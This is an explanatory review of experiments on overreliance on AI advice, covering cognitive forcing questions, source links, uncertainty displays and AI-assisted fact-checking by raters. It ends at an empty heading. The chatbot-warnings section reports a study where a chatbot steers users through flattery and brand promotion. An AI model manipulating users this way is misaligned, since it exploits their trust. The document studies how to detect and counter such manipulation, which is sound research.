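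### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI systems now show an execution plan, a list of the steps they propose for carrying out a request. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether asking people questions about the plan helps them notice that it is flawed. In the study, 214 people in the United Kingdom and the United States reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks.

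The first task, a short library notice, was a warm-up. The others were an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a tidied-up set of council minutes and a summary of a news article. OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone saw the same ones. Three plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps. Checking took much more reading than in the meal task. For example, the product reviews were 971 words long, and the AI's draft added another 521.

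Participants rated how ready the work was to use, went through one of four procedures, rated it again and wrote feedback:

- **Assumptions (45 people):** they picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed, either from a list of options or in their own words.
- **What if (50 people):** they chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
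- **Both (59 people):** they answered the assumption questions, then the what-if questions.
- **No questions (60 people):** they clicked a button to proceed.

The researchers counted feedback as overreliant if it accepted work with a planted error, and as underreliant if it rejected work without one. Nobody did the tasks without AI, so the study has no unaided baseline.

Overreliance was lowest among people who answered the assumption questions and highest among those who answered the what-if questions. The test statistic implies a gap of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points, unless nearly everyone or hardly anyone missed the errors. No other difference in overreliance was statistically significant. The assumption questions did not clearly reduce overreliance compared with having no questions, although the paper's abstract credits them with reducing it most effectively.

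The questions may still have helped. With groups this small, the study would have missed a true ten-point reduction more often than not. The group without questions also had to rate the work twice and write feedback, and everyone knew that good feedback could earn a bonus. Those tasks and the bonus may already have made people more careful, leaving less room for the questions to help.

The assumption questions may have made checking easier as well as making people pause, because GPT-4o wrote their answer options separately for each step of the plan, which gave people extra information about what to check. The what-if questions came from a general template and directed people to the most critical step, which didn't help in the task where the error consisted of irrelevant steps. The experiment therefore can't show whether the assumption questions did better because they prompted a better kind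 of thinking or because they made checking easier.

When the AI's work had no planted error, people who answered the assumption questions had the lowest rate of underreliance, and people who were given no questions had the highest. None of these differences was significant, but there was no sign that the questions made people reject good work. Across all groups, people judged the error-free work more accurately than the work with errors.

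### A regression that points the other way

The researchers also ran a regression on the accuracy of people's feedback, to allow for differences between participants and tasks. Its results, as the paper describes them, reverse the raw ones:

| | Raw results | Regression as described |
|---|---|---|
| Most to least accurate group | Assumptions, both, no questions, what if | What if, no questions, both, assumptions |
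| Work with a planted error | Judged less accurately | Judged more accurately |

The regression gives the assumptions group an odds ratio of 0.45 compared with no questions (*p* = 0.002). Taken literally, this result means the questions cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half, which would undermine the paper's main recommendation.

The most likely explanation is that the regression predicted inaccurate feedback and the text mistakenly says it predicted accurate feedback. Differences between participants could not explain why the order of the tasks flips, because every participant did all five. If the text is wrong, the assumption questions cut the odds of a wrong judgement by 55%, which would be stronger evidence for them than the raw comparison. It would also remove another surprising result, that people who scored higher on open-minded thinking gave less accurate feedback. But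 this explanation is inferred from the pattern of results, and until someone confirms it, the regression can't show whether the questions helped.

### What the questions cost, and how people felt about them

After each task, participants rated mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 1 to 5. The average workload rating did not differ significantly among the four groups (*p* = 0.39). Ratings did differ clearly between the warm-up and the longer tasks, so they could detect a large difference in effort. But comparisons between different people are less sensitive, so the ratings could have missed a small added burden.

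People who answered only the assumption questions found them less mentally demanding than people who answered both kinds did. Yet people rated the combination as the most helpful. It did not clearly improve their feedback compared with no questions, so feeling helped does not reliably show that they caught more errors. O'Sullivan and Schofield found the same mismatch among doctors who liked a diagnostic checklist that did not make them more accurate.

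Participants also rated how much the procedure had made them think critically. People who were given no questions gave the lowest ratings, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.61). Ghosh and colleagues treated a changed readiness rating as a sign that someone had reconsidered how far to trust the work, so the experiment has no simple result for trust. People who answered the assumption questions changed their ratings more often than people who were given no questions, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for differences between individuals and tasks. Ratings could also change in either direction, so a change was not necessarily an improvement.

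In separate interviews, 12 people tried the assumption questions, the what-if questions and the version without questions. Six preferred the assumption questions, four the what-if questions and one no questions. The questions prompted people to return to the plan, and often to the source material, including some who had barely looked at either. One participant first skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it, then found that the AI had assumed access to information not in the source. Others found the questions tiring or redundant, and one said the what-if version "interrupted my thought process".

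### Psychiatric emergencies

In *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition*, Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) studied a harder kind of decision with 373 participants: assessing the risk that someone in a psychiatric crisis would become violent. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing interventions did not reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced into participants' decisions, particularly among those with low Need for Cognition.

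In this setting, an AI is biased if it makes systematically different recommendations for different groups of people. Bias can be hard to notice even when someone pauses over a single case, because there is no error as definite as a missing burger bun. If an AI overstates the risk of violence for one group of patients, a recommendation to call the police may look reasonable for each patient, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares many similar patients from different groups.

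People cannot confirm a prediction of violence on the spot either, so a pause gives them time to check it but no way to do so. That could explain the psychiatric result, but another possible explanation is that the interventions were too weak to make people think at all.

An earlier experiment changed the form of the advice instead. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when a biased AI only flagged a risk, without recommending an action.

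A flag does not tell people what to do, so they still have to decide for themselves. That may protect their judgement better than giving them an answer and then trying to slow them down before they accept it. However, the two experiments do not compare these approaches directly. A fair test would use the same cases and randomly assign people to get a recommendation, a recommendation with forcing, or a flag.

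### How much a null result can rule out

A statistically non-significant result does not show that an intervention has no effect. Suppose forcing lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 64% to 48%, as in the meal experiment. A study with 100 people in each group, each judging one wrong answer, would fail to find a significant difference about 36% of the time. If the true reduction were only ten percentage points, that figure would be about 70%.

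The range of effects that fit the data is more informative. If that range runs from a three-point reduction to a three-point increase, a large benefit is unlikely. If it runs from a 20-point reduction to a five-point increase, forcing might be very useful or slightly harmful.

The psychiatric experiment is evidence that forcing does not always work when AI advice is misleading. But even a precise null result applies only to the interventions and decisions that the researchers tested, so the experiment does not overturn the finding that forcing helped people notice visible errors in meals.

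The same caution applies to Need for Cognition. The psychiatric result fits the view in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that forcing benefits high scorers more, but that view rests partly on the meal experiment, which did not establish a difference. In the writing experiment, Need for Cognition was only marginally associated with accuracy, and the direction of the association is uncertain because of the apparent reversal in the regression.

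### Warnings during a chatbot conversation

*AI Watchdog* also tested forcing in conversations with a chatbot. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation, and at certain points the chatbot tried to steer them by flattering them, promoting a brand or using another manipulative tactic. A separate program warned some participants when it detected one of these tactics. Others learned about the tactics beforehand. Half of each group also had to write a response to the program's prompts, which was the forcing intervention. This made four groups, and a fifth had no help.

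People without help followed 71.7% of the recommendations that involved manipulation. Warnings during the conversation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the others. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show whether requiring a written response weakened the warnings, made no difference or helped a little.

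The measure also doesn't quite match overreliance, because a recommendation can serve the user well even if the chatbot promotes it unfairly. And people could resist the steering without reporting it. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, but the warnings changed what many of them chose.

A prompt that requires an answer can compete with the conversation for attention. *AI Watchdog* cites brain-imaging research in which people disregarded security warnings more often when the warnings interrupted another task than when they appeared at a quieter moment. If forcing works the same way, people may answer a question quickly and with little thought in the middle of a task, but might think more about it at a natural break.

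Forcing interventions need not add much delay. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had an AI phrase its assessment of an argument as a question. *AI Watchdog* reports that people judged the arguments better with these questions than with ordinary explanations or no feedback. Like the assumption questions about execution plans, these questions can show people where to look as well as prompt them to think, so part of their benefit may come from making the check easier.

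*Who Does What?* (2026), an analysis of the roles that people give language models in decisions, cites evidence that forcing interventions can increase automation bias. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians. Someone who sees too many alerts may start dismissing even the important ones without reading them.

### One session or months of use

Alert fatigue comes from repetition, so most experiments on forcing cannot detect it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions tests interventions within a single session, so it can't show whether their effects last. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the writing experiment about an hour, but someone who reviews AI drafts at work might answer the same assumption questions hundreds of times.

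The closest evidence that forcing interventions could lose their effect with repetition comes from computer security. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, tracked people's responses to repeated warnings using brain imaging, eye tracking and field experiments. According to *AI Watchdog*, this research shows that people pay less attention to a warning as they get used to it, although changing its appearance can slow the decline. Similarly, people might start checking their phones during a 30-second wait or repeating their last answer to a familiar question.

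Overreliance may also grow with use. In a doctoral thesis, Zhang, first author on the biography experiment, reports that people without specialist knowledge were especially prone to it after repeated interactions with an AI. The thesis did not test forcing, but if people accept more wrong answers as they grow used to an AI, an intervention that works in the first session has more overreliance to counter in later ones.

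Practice could also have the opposite effect, because people who answer questions about plans every day might learn where plans usually go wrong and check them faster and better. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* cites research by Riedl and Bogert, who followed chess players' use of AI feedback over time and found that players improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to engage with it.

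To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to assign people to use an AI with or without forcing for weeks, plant comparable errors early and late, and see whether the gap between the groups shrinks. They would also need to test both groups without the AI at the end, because an intervention could keep reducing overreliance while people's own judgement gets worse. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, existing long-term studies have focused on whether people rely on AI appropriately, leaving open whether they can still reason well without it.

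## Source links beside chatbot answers

Many chatbots put links to web pages beside their answers. A link makes checking easier because the reader doesn't have to search for a source. But it helps correct an error only if the reader opens the page, reads the relevant passage and changes their answer. A reader who never opens the link may become more confident in a wrong answer, since an answer with sources looks better researched.

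### Right and wrong answers, with and without links

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on links and explanations with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one response from a fictional AI system called Theta. The response gave a right or wrong answer, with or without a paragraph of explanation and with or without three links. Each participant saw each of the eight combinations once.

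To find questions that people could not answer from memory, the researchers tried 32 on a pilot group of 50 and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. The linked pages were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. Participants could open the pages, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. Each participant earned a flat $3.75, and none learned during the test how often Theta was right.

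| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct final answers overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Opened a link, Theta right | – | – | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Opened a link, Theta wrong | – | – | 27.9% | 22.1% |
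| Minutes per question, Theta right | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Minutes per question, Theta wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without links, agreement rose 11 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones. Taken alone, the 4.6-point increase could be due to chance, since a rough calculation gives a range from about −2 to 11 points. But the researchers found no sign that explanations affected agreement differently when Theta was wrong than when it was right.

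Links had different effects on right and wrong answers (*p* = 0.002). Without an explanation, links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. People also spent half a minute longer on wrong answers with links than on those without, perhaps because some people found a contradiction and tried to resolve it.

The choice of questions explains part of the high overreliance. Participants agreed with Theta's bare answers more often when those answers were wrong, so the wrong answers must have seemed more plausible. The experiment had no group without AI, but the pilot suggests that more than half of participants would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. The differences between columns are therefore better evidence about links than the overall levels are. Even with links, participants got only about half the questions right, which is what they would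 have scored by copying Theta every time.

Adding an explanation to the links made people 6.5 points more accurate when Theta was right and 8.7 points less accurate when it was wrong. On these figures, the explanation improves users' overall accuracy if the AI is wrong less than about 43% of the time. Most chatbots are wrong less often than that, so a company that judged its design by users' overall accuracy would include the explanation, even though users would then accept more of the wrong answers.

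Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations of Brazil and South America as 213 million and 430 million, which is about half. Readers could check this answer with one division, without clicking a link. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. But the contradictions arose by accident in ChatGPT's text, and the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

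### After the click

Participants opened at least one link in 26% of the cases where they could (318 of 1,232). Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one and 45 did so every time. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT on a video call, and they checked the sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT gave any. People may check more when someone is watching, or when they have to explain what they are doing.

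For Theta's wrong answers, the shares of participants who nevertheless gave the right answer were:

| | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|
| No links in the response | 19.5% |
| Links, but the participant opened none | 24.2% |
| Links, and the participant opened at least one | 37.0% |

Even participants who opened a source accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. Kim and colleagues recorded clicks but not reading, so these participants may have closed the page before they found the relevant passage, misunderstood it, or read it correctly and trusted Theta anyway. A link that opens at the right sentence would help with the first problem but not the last.

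The 16 people in the earlier study who thought aloud did somewhat better. When they checked the sources behind a wrong answer, they rejected the answer seven times and accepted it four times. One of them had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant at first accepted its answer, then noticed the mistake when checking the sources and corrected it.

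In the break-even rule, *d* is the share of errors that a check catches. Without links, participants accepted 80.5% of Theta's wrong answers. If opening a link lowered this to 63%, it caught about 22% of the errors they would otherwise have accepted. Most of the overreliance would therefore remain even if everyone clicked. The true value of *d* may be lower, because the people who chose to click may already have been more careful.

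Participants also took longer when they clicked, spending 2.11 minutes on questions where they opened a link and 1.08 minutes where they had links but opened none. At the study's typical pay of $14.70 an hour, the extra minute is worth about 25 cents. Those who clicked were 11 percentage points more accurate overall. Even if clicking caused the whole difference, it would be worth the time only to someone who valued a right answer at about $2.30 or more. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers, so it isn't surprising that most of them didn't open the links.

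### Links as a sign of credibility

Links changed both how often people accepted Theta's answers and how they judged them. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links raised participants' average rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.9 to 5.4, although 68% of those answers were wrong. Some participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had sources.

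Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tried to separate the effect of seeing a citation from the effect of its content. Their 303 participants each typed ten questions of their own into a website, which returned ChatGPT answers of up to three sentences. Each group saw no citation, one or five with each answer. For some groups, the citations were pages that a Google search had found for the answer. Other groups got random citations from earlier participants' questions, which usually had nothing to do with the answer. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

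Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so the first citation raised trust and four more made no clear difference. In the researchers' model, having a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, but if the citation was random, that gain fell by 0.27, to about 0.13.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even with random citations, but the increase of 0.13 points is too small to establish this. A rough calculation puts the change between about −0.1 and 0.3 points. The real range is wider, because the analysis treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people.

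Participants checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. Checking meant only moving the mouse over the citation number, which showed the page's address. Most people who saw a random citation therefore could not tell that it was irrelevant. When participants did look at the address of a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citation.

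People who checked citations trusted the answers less. Seeing an unsuitable address may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. People who had checked a random citation did not trust the next few answers any less, which fits the second explanation better. That explanation also fits *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study in which people who trusted the AI less made more use of the evidence behind its verdicts. If doubt comes first, links mostly help people who are already suspicious and do little to warn people who are not.

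*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that in a large experiment, published as *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), people trusted AI search results more when the results included links, even wrong or made-up ones. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, but people felt no need to check them. Those who did check often went to the same sources that Copilot had used, which can reveal misreporting by Copilot but not errors in the sources themselves.

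In Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), 12 undergraduates used nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and judged whether the answers were accurate. The researchers did not mention the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Most chatbots still scored above 4 out of 5 for satisfaction. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots or to estimate how often people click, and the chatbots' designs may have changed since the researchers collected their data in July 2025.

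Rates like these are also hard to compare across studies. Someone who opens one of the ten references beside each answer has checked every answer but clicked only 10% of the references. Ding and colleagues counted answers and included hovering, while Kim and colleagues also counted answers but included only clicks.

### When the AI shows its uncertainty

A chatbot could also help people decide which links to open by showing how uncertain its answer is. In the break-even rule, this would give them a better estimate of *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong, so they could focus on checking the doubtful answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with 400 people that tested highlighting of uncertain words, a permanent disclaimer and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in some settings, but they generally did not improve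 appropriate reliance. In some groups, people became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, looked at whether such displays affect checking itself. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared AI responses, half of which were wrong. They could open links in the response or use a Google search panel on the same screen. The researchers divided them into four equal groups:

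- **No uncertainty:** the response appeared without any indication of how sure the AI was.
- **Whole answer:** a bar showed one percentage for the entire response.
- **Each step:** a diagram listed arguments for and against the answer, each with its own percentage.
- **Each word:** red shading marked the words that the AI was least sure of.

People who saw uncertainty for each step checked outside sources less. Their average for link clicks was 0.32 per question, compared with 0.56 for people who saw no uncertainty, and their average for web searches was 0.25, compared with 0.34. The paper presents these figures as shares of questions, but they may be average numbers of clicks, because one range for link clicks runs to 103% and a share cannot exceed 100%. Other parts of the paper also give different figures for the same group. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its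 size.

People may have used the diagram instead of checking outside sources. It let them weigh arguments without leaving the page, and one participant saw no reason to verify an answer because the tool had summarised "all key information". But the arguments and the uncertainty percentages came from the same AI as the answer, and the researchers did not select responses in which the percentages were a good guide to errors. The other groups did not see the diagram's arguments, so the percentages may not have been what reduced checking.

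Less checking did not make people less accurate. The group shown the diagram got 64.6% of the questions right and the group shown no uncertainty got 65.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups accepted about half of the wrong answers. The people with the diagram may have chosen better what to check, since they searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Or outside checking may have been of little use on these questions. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got only half of the answers right.

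Shading individual words red did not clearly change how often people checked the answer, but it raised their agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Some participants used the red words to decide what to check, while others found them distracting. When only a few words are red, the rest of the response may look more reliable than it is.

### Labels, icons and excerpts

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of showing confidence and sources. In a June 2025 experiment, they showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug, either correctly or incorrectly. One wrong answer gave the drug's starting dose as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Beneath the answer, people saw a confidence label, a percentage, a speech bubble about confidence, source icons, source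 icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed, or nothing.

The displays made little difference to first impressions. People rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The researchers had assigned the markings regardless of whether the answer was right, yet the markings changed the ratings about as much as actual correctness did. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected their trust, but trust fell further after a high-confidence marking than after a low-confidence one.

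Participants could not click anything in the screenshots and had no decision to make, so the experiment measured their impressions of the answers, not whether they would rely on them. A source icon might still help someone who opens the page, even if it barely changes their first impression. A reassuring icon might also make people less likely to open the page.

The eight chatbot users the researchers interviewed disagreed about what a confidence figure means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Someone who reads "85% confident" that way will check less than someone who expects 15 wrong answers in 100.

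The same users preferred sources that unfold within the chat and show the exact passage behind a claim. This would shorten two of the steps, because readers would not have to leave the page or look for the passage. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) gives some evidence for such a design in a chatbot that analyses data. Clicking a citation opens a small window with the steps of the analysis and their results. People seemed to rate wrong claims as less accurate with these citations than with the program code or no explanation. They also seemed to rate right claims as more accurate with the citations than with no explanation. This is probably because the steps are easier to follow than code. These are only ratings of accuracy, though, and someone who doubts a claim may still act on it.

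### Checking a chatbot with the same chatbot

People can check a chatbot's answer without using the links beside it. In *The Decision to Verify* by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that had web access and gave links. The chatbot's first answer was right half the time. Participants could ask it more questions, click a button for a Google search or use any other website. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

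Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the question. In the study, 82 participants visited web pages other than AI tools on all six questions, while 63 never did. Checking did not differ detectably between right and wrong chatbot answers. Links from the chatbot accounted for only 1% of these page visits, so even people who always checked hardly used them. The search button on the screen may have drawn participants away from the links. The study probably understates how many people never check, because the researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished within five minutes.

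Half of the participants used a warm chatbot that included emojis and opened with "Amazing question!", and the other half used a neutral one. Warmth did not clearly change whether people checked. But when the first answer was wrong, the odds of choosing it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (*p* = 0.03).

Participants who said they trusted chatbots were less likely to visit other sites and more likely to send the chatbot further messages. This suggests that some participants used the chatbot to check its own answers. The study counted messages without sorting them by purpose, so some may have been ordinary follow-up questions.

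People who sent more messages or consulted other AI tools were slightly more accurate overall. But when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, neither of these steps had a clear benefit, and neither did visiting other websites. The researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict, and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. A person who searched the web could therefore read a page carefully and find the same mistake.

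Asking a chatbot again can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Kim and colleagues had their 16 ChatGPT users repeat each task with follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. People kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. One reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

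The more often a chatbot repeats its mistakes, the less a repeated answer should reassure someone. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, and when asked again it repeats 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A repeated answer still has a 17% chance of being wrong. If a separate source confirmed 95% of the right answers but only 10% of the wrong ones, a confirmed answer would have a 2.6% chance of being wrong.

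## Raters checking AI statements with evidence, verdicts and web search

Developers pay people to judge AI outputs so they can use the judgements to train and evaluate models. When a rater accepts a false statement, training can reward a model for text that only looks right, and an evaluation can make the model seem more accurate than it is.

Raters have the same options as a chatbot user who sees a source link, but checking is their job. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's fact-check help raters tell whether a statement is true.

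### The statements and the AI assistant

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae," from an answer about why some lakes are green. Three specially trained raters had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority's view as correct. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research studies. They had no special skill in fact-checking, and all of them could search the web.

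The AI assistant was a version of Gemini trained to check facts in five steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict, so if 20 of 33 usable runs agreed, it would be 61%.

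The assistant was right about 87.7% of the sentences. In a first round, 475 people working without it were right in 75.1% of their ratings. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of each sentence's raters. Using people's votes for these 280 sentences and the assistant's verdicts for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, better than either alone.

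The researchers then asked whether the assistant could help people with those 280 sentences. This was a hard test because the assistant was less accurate than the people it was helping.

### Ten ways to show the same fact-check

The second round had ten separate groups of about 72 people:

- **No help:** one group worked alone.
- **Search results:** one group saw the AI's web searches, with links and short extracts.
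- **Evidence:** one group saw the search results and a numbered list of the quotes the AI had selected, copied word for word from the web pages.
- **Reasoning, verdicts and confidence:** six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence.
- **Debate:** one group saw two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

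All of the groups with help also saw warnings that it could be misleading. These are the shares of correct ratings on the 280 sentences for three of the groups:

| | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the group's other two figures. Jain and colleagues report overall accuracy without help as 69.3% in the caption of their main chart but 67.3% in their statistical results. The gain from evidence would be four percentage points using the first figure and six using the second. It was probably six, because 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.

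Evidence was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy (*p* = 0.023). The researchers compared each of nine kinds of help with no help, so even if none of the nine worked, there would be up to a 19% chance of at least one difference this large. The improvement when the AI was right is better supported (*p* = 0.009). When the AI was wrong, evidence had no detectable effect on accuracy, but the groups were too small to rule out a drop of about six points.

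Showing people the AI's reasoning along with its verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw both gave the same wrong verdict in roughly 55% of cases, compared with about 38% for people without help. Also showing the AI's confidence changed little. People's accuracy was 84% when the AI was right and again about 45% when it was wrong.

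Neither search results alone nor the debate made a clear difference, whether the AI was right or wrong. People may have ignored both. The debate had twice as much text as any other kind of help, and the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue both sides.

### Evidence without a verdict

Whether to show raters the reasoning and verdicts along with the evidence depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the table, adding them raises accuracy by about 7 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 19 when it is wrong. Adding them therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong less than 7 ÷ (7 + 19), or about 27%, of the time. It was wrong on 39.5% of the 280 sentences, so raters were more accurate with evidence alone.

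The AI was wrong on only 12.3% of all 1,918 sentences. At the same rates, people would be more accurate with its verdicts than without them, but still only about 81% accurate. The developer would therefore do better to use the AI's verdicts without any raters.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They divided 80 people into five groups and asked each person to judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One group saw ten passages from Wikipedia, another saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation based on those passages, and a third saw both. A fourth saw two ChatGPT arguments side by side, one that the claim was true and one that it was false.

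| | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people judged about 73% of claims correctly with passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanations, and they took 2.53 minutes per claim with passages and 1.01 with explanations. However, people who read a wrong explanation were less accurate than people who saw only the claim. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed anything suspicious.

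Adding the passages to the explanation did not clearly help people catch errors, although they spent 2.7 minutes per claim and so must have read some of them. With only 16 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that showing the evidence beside a wrong verdict makes the verdict harmless.

Evidence alone may have succeeded because people had to reach their own conclusion, as they do in a forcing intervention. Jain and colleagues favour this explanation. Another possibility is that the AI often finds good evidence but misjudges it, so removing the verdict removes the mistake and keeps the evidence. The researchers sorted sentences only by whether the final verdict was right, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

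Both fit the argument that help is useful to the extent that it lets people verify an answer. A quote can do this, unlike a bare verdict. Reasoning falls in between because it can point raters to the relevant quote but also tells them how to interpret it.

People seem to value evidence when it is easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 participants decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. They could open two source documents on the same screen. Most said the documents were the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants used the documents less when the screen also showed a written explanation.

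An early version of that experiment asked people whether each claim was true. The first few testers concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI's verdict, so the researchers changed the question and limited people to five minutes per claim. People may hardly need the AI's verdict when they have good evidence and enough time.

### Better checking that took longer

Every kind of help increased the average time DeepMind's raters spent on each rating, so evidence did not help them by saving time. Search results alone added the most time, and evidence also added a good deal, perhaps because people followed the links and read the pages. Jain and colleagues show these times only in a chart, but their recruitment figures give a rough idea of the scale. People produced 25.2 ratings an hour in the first round, or one every 2.4 minutes, and 14.2 an hour in the second, or one every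 4.2 minutes. The second round added help but also used harder sentences, so the help can't account for the whole difference.

Evidence therefore raised the share of errors that a check catches (*d* in the break-even rule) without lowering the cost of the check (*c*). The maze experiments could not separate these two effects. DeepMind's raters also earned an hourly rate, so they lost no pay by checking more slowly, but somebody checking an answer in their own time might skip the quotes.

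The researchers also tested whether a reward would make people rely on the AI less. Raters in new groups received a bonus of an hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. For someone who rates 14 sentences in an hour, improving from 70% to 80% accuracy would raise the chance of the bonus from about 16% to 45%, which is worth about 17 minutes' pay on average.

The bonus slowed people down but did not clearly improve their overall accuracy, with or without help. Among people without help, accuracy on the sentences the AI had misjudged rose from 61.4% to 67.1% (*p* = 0.049). People who saw the reasoning and verdicts still judged only about 40% of those sentences correctly.

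This differs from the maze experiment, where a larger bonus reduced overreliance. People who put more effort into checking a maze path can see that it is wrong, but a rater who spends longer on a plausible argument may only become more familiar with it. The DeepMind bonus also depended on a whole session, so it was less closely tied to any one rating than the maze bonus was to any one maze.

### Practised raters and newer questions

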